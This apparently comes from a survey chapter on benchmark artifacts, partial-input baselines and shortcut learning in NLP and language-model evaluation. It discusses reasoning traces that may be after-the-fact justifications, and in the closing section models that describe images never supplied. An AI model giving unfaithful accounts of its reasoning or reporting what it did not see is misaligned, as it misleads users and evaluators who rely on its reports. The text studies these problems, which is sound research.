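|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.00% | 34.28% |
| MNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.52% | 35.45% |
| SPR | Templates about the participants in an event | 86.57% | 65.44% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.56% | 60.04% |
| JOCI | Software wrote them, and people rated how likely they were | 62.61% | 57.26% |
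| FN+ | Software replaced a word with a supposed paraphrase | 61.11% | 57.48% |

The MNLI figures come from its development set because the test labels aren't public. On the other four datasets, the model gave the most common label every time. Its largest relative gains over that baseline were on the two datasets where workers were asked to write sentences, as one would expect if writing habits are the cause. But software can also introduce artifacts. In FN+, bad paraphrases often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations." In a sample that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the sentences the model correctly called entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly called not entailed.

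Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran similar tests on questions about a passage, but made part of the input useless instead of deleting it. For the passage-only test, they shuffled the questions so that each passage kept its answer but came with an unrelated question. For the question-only test, when the model had to pick its answer from the passage, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them.

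| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verb | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, missing name | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (partial credit for overlapping words) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The Children's Book Test shows 20 sentences from a story and asks for a word missing from the next one. For verbs, the model did better without the story, presumably because the sentence with the gap contains most of the useful clues. Who-did-What removes a person's name from a news sentence and supplies another article on the same event. Each question has only 3.5 candidate answers on average, and the article often makes clear who its main figure is, regardless of the question. The CNN dataset replaces names with anonymous markers, which stops a model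 from relying on what it has learned about particular people.

Kaushik and Lipton also tested bAbI, a set of 20 tasks built from short stories that a program generates from templates. Without a usable question, their model was right more than half the time on 14 of the 20 tasks. On one task, it scored 60% without a usable question and 39% with one.

They concluded that SQuAD was unusually well designed. This is compatible with the input-reduction study, in which a SQuAD model kept its answers when questions were cut to a word or two, because the two tests work differently. Several SQuAD questions share each passage, so a model that sees only the passage, or always sees the question "did", has to give all of them the same answer and will usually be wrong. Input reduction instead searches for a separate fragment for each question and stops before the answer changes. A dataset can therefore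 require models to use the question, even though a model trained on it stays confident when it sees only a fragment of the question.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) lists several regularities in VQA, a dataset of questions about images. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is right for 39% of those that begin "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy. This happens because people looked at the image while they wrote the question, and hardly anyone asks whether there is a clock tower unless there is one. The question writers were told to ask only things that require the image to answer, but that didn't prevent the problem.

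A model given only the questions scored 48.21%, compared with 27.38% for always answering "yes" and 60.36% for the best model with access to the images. Goyal and colleagues then tried to remove the regularities. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 photos similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. On the resulting dataset, the same question-only model scored 41.40%.

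The drop matters more than its size may suggest, because a model that sees only the question must give the same answer for both photos in a pair, so it can get at most half of the paired questions right. Workers also found no suitable second photo for 22% of the questions, which left those questions unpaired. One example was a question about the colour of a banana, where the second photo had to show a banana that wasn't yellow.

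### Artifacts in newer datasets

Language models now write many datasets, and their text can contain stronger annotation artifacts than text written by people. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, the same instructions as the SNLI workers. A hypothesis-only classifier scored between 86% and 96% on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on the workers' sentences.

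GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by putting the people in water. For two women hiking in the wilderness, it wrote that two women are swimming in a pool. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its 133,629 training pairs, only a third of which are contradictions. The instructions influenced the wording here too. Their sample contradiction has pets sitting on a couch, and "couch" strongly predicts contradiction in both SNLI and Mistral's sentences.

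Tests for AI agents can also have artifacts. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks in which a model reads the log of an agent's failed run and must identify the step that went wrong. To find a mistake, a model should have to compare steps, for example by noticing that the agent declares a book ready to place when an earlier step shows it hasn't found one. But a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately picked the faulty step every time in one group of 311 runs and 95.2% of the time in another group of 3,276.

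The first group also has a simpler clue, which comes from how the benchmark's makers inserted the errors. They added an instruction at one step and let the agent continue, but in 310 of the 311 runs, the faulty step is the last one with any reasoning text.

### What a high score proves

A high score from a partial-input baseline proves that a model can do well on the dataset without the ability the dataset was supposed to measure. It takes further experiments to establish whether a model with the full input does well for the same reason.

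Xu and Gao's results on agent logs show why testing whether a dataset contains a clue is different from testing whether a model relies on it. Without special training on these logs, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 found the faulty step in 58.8% and 57.2% of the 311 runs. In the original logs, the last reasoning marked the error because the reasoning fields after it were empty. When Xu and Gao filled those fields with plausible text, the two models lost 4.2 and 9.0 points. Two smaller models trained on the benchmark's labels started at 99.7% to 100% and lost between 31 and 99 points. All four models could have used the clue, but only the two trained on the labels depended heavily on it.

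A high score from a hypothesis-only model doesn't prove that the model is using an artifact. On SPR, the hypothesis-only model reached 86.57% accuracy, beating the best published result of 80.6%. It correctly labeled "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false. That experts are sentient and campaigns aren't is a fact about the world, not a quirk of the dataset. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge can be a legitimate part of understanding language, but they think an interesting test of inference should also require the premise.

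### What a low score leaves open

Gururangan and colleagues released the test items that their fastText baseline got wrong as a "hard" test set. But which items count as hard depends on the baseline. FastText missed 33% of SNLI, while a hypothesis-only model built on BERT missed just under 30%.

Keeping only the hard items can also create new artifacts, as Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word in neutral and entailed sentences, so it would become a clue to those labels instead.

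Sometimes a baseline fails because the model isn't good enough. Poliak and colleagues' model learned nothing useful on four datasets, one of which is built from pronoun puzzles. In that dataset, the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient" is paired with one hypothesis in which the dogs are obedient and another in which the people are. Most readers could pick the true hypothesis without seeing the premise, but the model scored 49.95%. The dataset has only about 3,400 pairs, including those kept for testing, so the model had little to learn from, and a better model might well succeed.

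Feng and colleagues (2019) raise a more basic problem, which is that even a perfect partial-input baseline would miss patterns that exist only in the combination of the two parts. To show this, they made three copies of every SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model is given the same sentence with three different labels, so its accuracy can't exceed one in three, while a model with the full input can read the answer from the premise.

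A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so they designed another that puts one code word in the premise and a second in the hypothesis. Only the two words together determine the label.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

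Every row and every column contains each label once, so seeing only "A" or only "B" gives no information about the label, but anyone who sees both can look it up. If the code words are the entire input, both partial-input baselines score one in three, while a model that has memorised the nine combinations scores 100% without understanding any English.

The real SNLI contains a milder pattern of this type. Gururangan and colleagues found that in 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. Since a third of all pairs are entailments, about 96% of pairs with this property are entailments. A model could exploit this while ignoring word order, and would then judge that "the actor paid the doctor" entails "the doctor paid the actor". A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect the pattern, because it depends on both sentences.

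To look for more patterns like this in SNLI, Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Their BERT classifier scored 70.10% from the hypothesis alone, 74.6% with the noun and 88.28% with the whole premise. They describe the improvement as solving 15% of the hard items, which works out as follows:

- Hard items, which the hypothesis-only model gets wrong: 100 − 70.10 = 29.90% of the test set
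- Gain from the noun: 74.6 − 70.10 = 4.5 points
- Share of the hard items: 4.5 / 29.90 = 0.15

This is a net figure, so if the extra noun also made the model fail on some items it had previously got right, the model must have solved more than 15% of the hard ones. Adding one noun gives about a quarter of the 18-point gain from adding the whole premise.

In one of these items, the premise describes a young boy hanging on a pole and smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is that the boy is crying. The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment". Given the word "camera", it switched to the correct answer, "contradiction". The most similar training examples had children smiling at a camera in the premise and crying in the hypothesis.

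Feng and colleagues probably go too far in counting the whole gain as an artifact on the grounds that the noun is useless to people. People do tend to smile for cameras, and in the bamboo-stick item the premise's last noun, "dock", is some evidence for a hypothesis about people on a loading dock. The experiment shows that SNLI has patterns its hypothesis-only baseline misses, but some of the 4.5 points may come from sensible guesses.

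Passing a partial-input test is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is sound, even when the test was part of the dataset's design. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, uses answer options selected because they fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that the best initial score was 59% and that BERT soon reached 86%. BERT may have used artifacts that the filtering missed, although a better model should score higher even without them.

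### Is every single-word clue spurious?

Researchers call a correlation spurious when they think a model shouldn't rely on it. The correlation between "cat" and contradiction is clearly spurious, but it is much less clear whether the one between "amazing" and positive film reviews is.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, say that "amazing" is spurious too. They argue that a text's meaning comes from how its words combine, and that negation, sarcasm or other context can reverse any word's usual effect. In a test of language understanding, therefore, no word should help predict the answer by itself. A review known only to contain "amazing" should be equally likely to be positive or negative. They call a task that meets this condition for every individual feature a competency problem.

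They also explain why real datasets fail the condition. Suppose that reviews containing "amazing" would be half positive and half negative if nobody had any habits. Whenever a writer thinks of a negative one, however, the writer discards it with probability r and starts again. The share of positive reviews among those that remain is

(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Collecting more reviews from the same writers doesn't bring the share back to 50%, but it does make the imbalance easier to detect. A share of 52.6% is well within what chance would produce in 100 reviews containing the word, but in 10,000 it is more than five standard errors from 50%. Large datasets therefore tend to have more detectable artifacts.

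When Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, they found many more clues to the label than earlier lists had included. The two most statistically significant for the neutral label were "for" and "to". To see whether such clues affect a model, they gave an SNLI classifier inputs in which one sentence was a single word and the other was empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked to it statistically with the 50 most weakly linked. The classifier's average probability for the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher with the strongly linked words. They caution that a model may treat a word differently in a normal sentence.

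Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with the example "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews, and both correlations are spurious by Gardner and colleagues' definition. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. The "pizza" correlation will fail on reviews by people who dislike pizza. The "amazing" correlation will fail on sentences like "the pizza wasn't amazing", but it would reverse altogether only if the word changed meaning.

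Eisenstein also shows that words can be informative even when the writers aren't biased. Suppose nine in ten reviewers state their opinion directly ("was delicious", "was disappointing") and the tenth uses a negation ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"). "Delicious" then appears in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, so if there are equally many of each, 90% of the reviews containing the word are positive. For every word to be uninformative, people would have to use negation exactly half the time, which nobody does. Even then, changing "was" to "wasn't" would reverse a review's meaning, so a word that predicts nothing by itself can still affect the answer.

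Nearly every word is correlated with some label, so statistics alone can't identify the dangerous correlations. Eisenstein argues that identifying them requires knowledge of the subject. For example, someone has to know about films and reviews to say that an actor's name shouldn't affect whether a review is positive, however well the name predicts the label.

The two positions suit different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gardner and colleagues concede that "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately. Their condition makes sense for testing whether a model can combine words, since a model that can pass by spotting single words hasn't shown that it can combine them. Eisenstein's approach is better for predicting which models will fail on new data, because it separates "pizza" from "amazing", which Gardner and colleagues' condition can't do.

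Even as a standard for tests, the single-word condition isn't sufficient. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a tiny training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the condition holds. But a model could memorise the four phrases and misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". Removing the clues from pairs of words too would only move the problem to longer phrases, and removing them from every combination would leave the model nothing to learn.

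A correlation can be both an artifact and a legitimate clue. SNLI's workers made "not" a stronger clue to contradiction than it should be, but the word can still determine the correct label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, ask whether changing a word changes the correct label. Replacing a director's name in a film review normally doesn't, so a model should ignore the name. But if the premise is that a sum grows over time and the hypothesis is that it will not grow, removing "not" removes the contradiction. A model has to use that word, although it shouldn't answer "contradiction" every time the word appears.

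Researchers rarely settle the question with a formal definition. Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed the literature in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* and found very few papers that used a causal definition. In most, researchers judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it would hold on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it could cause harm. These standards can conflict. The knowledge that campaigns aren't sentient will hold on new data, people use it, and it harms nobody, but it fails on relevance because it lets a model answer without reading the premise. The missing reasoning text in the agent logs also fails on relevance, and it fails on new data because an ordinary agent doesn't stop recording its reasoning when it makes a mistake.

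## When partial evidence is a shortcut and when it is inference

Calling a clue a shortcut means predicting that it will stop working when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. One example is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for instance by a metal token visible in the scans, and used how common pneumonia was at each one to make its predictions.

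### An exact definition

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. Some rules fit such pictures better than others.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same corners | Shapes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
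| Say "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Fit the training pictures and nothing else | works | fails | fails |
| Go by the corner | works | works | fails |
| Go by the shape | works | works | works |

The network learned to rely on the corner. Its high score on new pictures of the same kind didn't reveal this, because the corner rule and the shape rule give the same answer for all of them. When the researchers moved the shapes, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

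A shortcut is a rule that gets ordinary test examples right but fails on changed examples that the intended rule would still get right. The tester decides which rule is intended. Geirhos and colleagues accept that this is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations.

The definition depends on choosing the right changes. A model that calls "The campaign was sentient" false without reading the premise will be right for almost any new text, so ordinary texts may not reveal the shortcut. A premise from a cartoon about a sentient campaign would reveal it, because a model that reads the premise will call the sentence true and a model that ignores it will be wrong. Ignoring the premise is a shortcut in a test of inference, even though the model is relying on the sound knowledge that campaigns aren't sentient.

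A bias is a tendency to give certain answers regardless of the input. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed models the four options for each question in a law exam without the question itself. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A 92% of the time. A bias like this works as a shortcut only if A is correct more often than the other options.

A memorised answer helps with only one item, so it resembles the rule that fits only the training pictures. However, a public test may be in a model's training data, in which case a high score could come from either memory or skill.

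A sound guess can be hard to distinguish from a shortcut because both can use the same regularity. Cows usually stand on grass, so someone who sees a brown shape in a distant meadow can sensibly say it is probably a cow. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and may see grazing sheep on a green hillside with no animals. The person would drop the guess if a closer look contradicted it, whereas the networks relied on the background even though they had the whole picture. A guess is sound if the clue makes the answer more likely, the confidence is no higher than the clue warrants, and better evidence can overturn it.

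### The argument from fragments to shortcuts

The argument that confidence on incomplete inputs reveals shortcut reasoning has four steps:

1. The fragment lacks the evidence that the right answer depends on.
2. The model answers confidently anyway.
3. So the answer comes from something other than the ability that the test should measure.
4. So the model relies on that same thing when it has the whole input.

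The first claim is often false of inputs that only look like nonsense, since a sentence with its words sorted or a set of scattered pixels can still contain information about the answer. It is true of the football question that names no team. The second claim is well supported for input reduction, because Feng and colleagues read the model's probabilities directly.

Even when both are true, the third doesn't necessarily follow. An input without the question can still contain enough information to work out roughly what the question was. A model that reconstructs the missing question and then answers it is using much of the knowledge it would need if the question were included.

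### Multiple choice without the question

Multiple-choice tests are useful here because an experimenter can remove the question and leave the options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the options from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a short description continues). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a program that always picks the most common answer. Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%.

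The researchers tested for memorisation by restoring the question and making the options useless, for example by printing the correct answer under all four letters. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. The test would miss a model that had seen the same questions with the options in a different order.

To see how far a model could get by favouring certain phrases, they also showed it one option at a time and asked whether that option was correct. They converted the four verdicts into a score comparable with four-way accuracy:

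- 1/4 if the model rejects every option
- 0 if it accepts some option but not the right one
- 1/n if it accepts n options and the right one is among them

A model that sees the options one at a time and accepts the right one and one wrong one scores 0.5. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they were probably comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the models scored higher when they saw one option at a time. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal which ending is correct.

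Finally, the researchers asked each model to write the question it thought the options belonged to, and then to answer it. On ARC and MMLU, the models were about as accurate this way as when they answered directly from the options. The researchers also examined 43 ARC items for which Llama 2 had written an answerable question and chosen the right option. Its question meant the same as the original in 42% of them and something different in the rest.

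Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 newer models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. All 12 scored well above chance when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Step-by-step reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models had the question, but in only 15 when they didn't.

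These results are better evidence about accuracy than about confidence, because the prompt told the models that the question was missing and that they should use "any strategy necessary" to choose. Under a more standard prompt, accuracy fell slightly for some models, mainly because they declined to answer. The researchers also added "I don't know" as a fifth option for six models on ARC and MMLU. Accuracy changed by less than five percentage points in every case, so the models rarely chose that option when they would otherwise have answered correctly.

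### What the reasoning traces reveal

To find out how models choose an answer without seeing the question, one of the researchers sorted 180 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its final answer) by the strategies they contained. The traces came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model on ARC, and half of them led to correct answers.

In some traces, the model recalled facts that made an option true, or eliminated false options, such as one that had spiders eating grass. In others, it noticed what the options had in common or guessed the question. These strategies draw on knowledge or reasoning that a science test might reasonably measure. A smaller share of traces used shallow cues, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. On ARC, using a shallow cue roughly halved the odds that a trace ended in the right answer, but on MMLU no strategy made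 a significant difference.

When a trace guessed at the question, the guess matched the original in 83% of successes and 9% of failures on ARC, and in 77% and 13% on MMLU. Much of this gap would appear even if the models did not work out the question before answering. A model that chose an option for some other reason and then invented a question to fit it would also match the original far more often when its choice was right, because a question whose answer is a wrong option can hardly be the original. The 83% figure is therefore good evidence that models can recover the question from the options, but weaker evidence that they choose their answers this way.

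Balepur, Desai and Rudinger made three checks on whether the traces are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model really reached its answer:

1. They compared each model's answers with and without reasoning. The answers agreed far more often than chance, so asking for a trace didn't greatly change the model's behaviour.
2. They gave the traces to GPT-5 and asked which option the model had chosen. GPT-5 was right more than 90% of the time, so the traces do support the answers.
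3. They tampered with the options of 42 questions that the models had answered correctly. They repeated the right answer, added a synonym of it, replaced an option with nonsense such as "banana", or made the right answer false. Each time, the model either changed its answer or mentioned the oddity.

An unfaithful trace could pass all of these. A model can reach the same answer by different routes, and a justification that it makes up afterwards will support the answer just as well as a true account. A banana among statements about ecology is hard to overlook, but subtler cues in a badly written test, such as a slight difference in phrasing, could affect a model's choice without appearing in its trace. The researchers call the traces "soft evidence" about how a model could have succeeded.

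The same doubt affects a stricter method of counting shortcuts. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) had three strong models answer from the options alone and guess the question. It counted a shortcut only if the models chose correctly but guessed a different question. In one example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut, or because it inferred that the question is about recycling.

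On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of items from the options alone, but only 6% met the stricter condition. The true share of shortcuts is probably higher than 6%, because when all the options are statements about one topic, a model can easily guess the question, whether or not it used that guess to choose its answer.

### Options that give themselves away

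Some benchmarks clearly have shortcuts in their answer options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, and tested it on items it had not seen.

| Benchmark | Trained on options only | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 83% | 50% |
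| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 51% | 10% |

Two of these are repaired versions of earlier tests. TruthfulQA went from four options to two after other researchers showed that choosing the odd one out worked well. The same method scored 87% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag, so the cleaning made this problem worse.

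Knowledge may explain part of these scores, since a model may know which of two statements about a misconception is true. But on MMLU-Pro, the same model scored only 23% when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with the options without training it. Training on the options of other questions raised this to 41%. A model learns little law or chemistry from lists of options, so most of the gain probably comes from learning how right and wrong options differ in style. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which may have made them easier to recognise.

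Ovcharov's law exam is harder to classify. Its 11,990 questions come from Ukraine's test for candidates for appellate judgeships. One asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the right answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions". A wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't the wording of the civil code. Anyone who knows the code well could reject that option without seeing the question.

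Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 38.3% of the time from the options alone. Ovcharov tried to fix this by showing Haiku each item eight times with the options in random order, then removing the items it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

Before treating such a score as evidence that a model has read the options, Ovcharov subtracts what its position habit would earn. If q is the share of the model's answers at a position and g is the share of right answers there, then

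habit = q_A × g_A + q_B × g_B + q_C × g_C + q_D × g_D

Llama 3.1 8B prefers A, and 29% of the right answers were under A, so its letter preference alone would earn 28.7%. It scored 29.2%, so it got almost nothing from the content. GPT-5.6 spread its answers evenly, which alone would earn 25.0%, so the other 26.5 points of its score must come from the options themselves. Of 18 models that took no part in the filtering, only four gained more than about three points in this way.

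Memory of the exam, which has been public since 2024, doesn't seem to explain the gains. Ovcharov tested for it by hiding a wrong option and asking models to reproduce it, a task that knowing the law wouldn't help with. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had gained 24.0 points from the options, reproduced the missing option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases. It was no more likely to answer those items correctly without the question than other items.

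In another experiment, Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in 197 questions with right answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 38.6% to 16.8% without the question, but only from 79.2% to 74.6% with it. Without the question, Sonnet had probably been picking the option that sounded most like real law. That is a shortcut by the definition above, because it fails when every option is real law, while reading the question still works. But it takes legal knowledge, and Sonnet hardly needed it when it had the question. The 16.8% score is below chance, so the rewritten options must have a pattern of their own.

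In a set of Swiss law exams, the answer options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question, so the options alone contain nothing to judge. GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% on these exams without the question and 80.8% with it.

Ovcharov didn't test any lawyers, so it is unknown whether a good one would do as well as GPT-5.6 if both saw only the options. Psychologists have run that kind of comparison on reading tests.

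### Students without the passage

In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave 197 college students reading questions without the passages. The questions came from the SAT, the American college admission test. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that performance on the task depends substantially on things unrelated to understanding the passages. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, a later study of the revised test, classed more than 60% of the test's items as flawed.

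Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave questions without passages to able students at eight secondary schools and asked about their strategies. The students most often mentioned choosing answers consistent with the other questions, and reconstructing the passage's main theme from the whole set of questions and answers. These strategies were also more successful than the others. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reported that the 350 students still did worse than 10,000 others who had the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions.

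The students' second strategy is much like question inference in language models. It also makes success without the passage seem less worrying, since working out a theme from scattered evidence is part of reading. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, used this argument to defend the SAT. They found that students guessed better when they saw more questions about the same missing passage, because each question reveals something about it. They argued that students look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage, which would explain why those who score well with it also tend to score well without it.

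Freedle and Kostin had earlier analyzed what students do when they have the passage. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply from their opponents, the pair measured 46 features of passages and 19 of questions. The passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variation in question difficulty, while the question features explained little. If so, students must have been using the passages.

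This is consistent with the finding that many items are answerable without a passage, because a test can have that flaw even if everyone who takes it reads every passage. The comparison with models is imperfect, though, because the students could read long before they saw an SAT question. A classifier trained on SNLI learned the task from examples in which a shortcut often worked, so its training did less to make it use the premise.

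### When the missing part is there

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether such a classifier uses the premise when it has one. They started with SNLI examples that a simpler model had got right, either from the hypothesis alone or from individual words and short phrases in both sentences. They kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed.

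In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking an ox in a lush green field, so the correct label is contradiction. The label changes to entailment with a new premise, in which the ox is carrying her through the middle of the Sahara. A model that uses only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times.

The classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data, usually followed the change. Each row of the table is based on 50 examples.

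| Original label | New label | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

Another 300 examples came from a related task, in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For instance, if the hypothesis is that a man in a restaurant is eating, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely. The researchers kept the third sentence and edited the hypothesis, and the model was right 75% to 76% of the time.

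The edits could have introduced new words that gave away the new label. To check, the researchers ran the model that uses only words and short phrases from the full input. It scored 16% on the edited SNLI examples and 24.3% on the others, well below the 33% and 50% expected from guessing. Word clues still pointed mostly to the old labels, but RoBERTa predicted the new labels in most cases.

It didn't always overcome them. It averaged 73% on the edited SNLI examples, compared with 91% on the normal test set, and it got most of the examples that changed from neutral to entailment wrong. One possible reason is that the model learned to treat added details and purposes as signs of neutrality. Another is that entailment is harder to establish, since the premise has to support everything in the hypothesis. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude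 that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but not proof that it is.

There is similar evidence for multiple choice. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) assembled 820 questions in pairs that share the same two options but have different answers. In one pair, for example, the answer is "the sun" to one question and "the rain" to the other. A model that ignores the questions can't beat chance on these pairs. They ranked 12 open models on these questions and on the benchmarks the questions came from. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, so no model got its rank mainly by relying on the options alone. But the rankings would also match if every model relied on the options to the same degree.

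*BenchMarker* provides a check that doesn't depend on rankings. If models used shortcuts when they had the question, they should do better on items that contain a shortcut. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, ten models scored 73% on those items and 77% on the rest. This doesn't support the idea that shortcuts inflate the scores, but it isn't conclusive, because the items with shortcuts may be harder.

The last step of the argument is nevertheless true of some models, such as the two that Xu and Gao trained on agent logs. In their training examples, a gap almost always marked the error, and it's plausible that this kind of training makes a model more likely to rely heavily on such a cue. Chandak and colleagues show how much the answer options can reveal, but accept that a model doesn't necessarily use this information when it also has the question.

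### How to settle a particular case

Repairing a flaw in the answer options can show whether a model's success depended on it. In an example from Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, the question is what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because everything else belongs in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

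That result shows how the model chose without the question, but not how it chooses with the question. Finding out requires testing the repaired item both with and without the question, as Ovcharov did with the rewritten law questions. If accuracy falls sharply only when the question is missing, the model was using the flaw as a substitute for the question. If accuracy also falls sharply when the question is included, the model was relying on the flaw even when it had the question.

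The other test is to edit the missing part and see whether the answer changes as it should. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals (2023)* automates this by replacing one part of an input with the same part of another example. A hypothesis paired with a random premise should usually become neutral, so a model that still answers "entailment" probably isn't using the premise. The test can't use items that the model already labeled neutral. It is also fairly easy to pass, because a model can detect that two sentences are about different things without using the details of either. Hand-written edits like Srikanth and Rudinger's take longer to produce but are a harder test.

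The model still answered "Stanford University" when "Broncos" was removed from the football question. To find out whether the model uses the team name when there is one, an experimenter would replace "Broncos" with "Panthers". If the answer changed to San Jose State, Stanford was only the model's default when the question had no team name. If the answer stayed the same, the model was not using the name in the full question either.

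## Answers about images that were never supplied

A question about an image that was never attached is the clearest current case of missing evidence. A shortened question may still contain clues that people overlook, but a missing image contains none, so anything a model reports seeing in it is invented. The model can sometimes guess the right answer because the question's wording makes that answer more likely, but it can't truthfully say that it saw the answer in the image.

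### What counts as a mirage

Asadi and colleagues introduced the term "mirage" in March 2026 for an answer that describes visual input that doesn't exist, without any hint that the model is unsure or making an assumption. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model invents details within a task it has otherwise understood. A model that reports a nonexistent red car in a user's street photo is hallucinating, but if the user attached no photo, the same report is a mirage because the model is wrong about having a photo at all.

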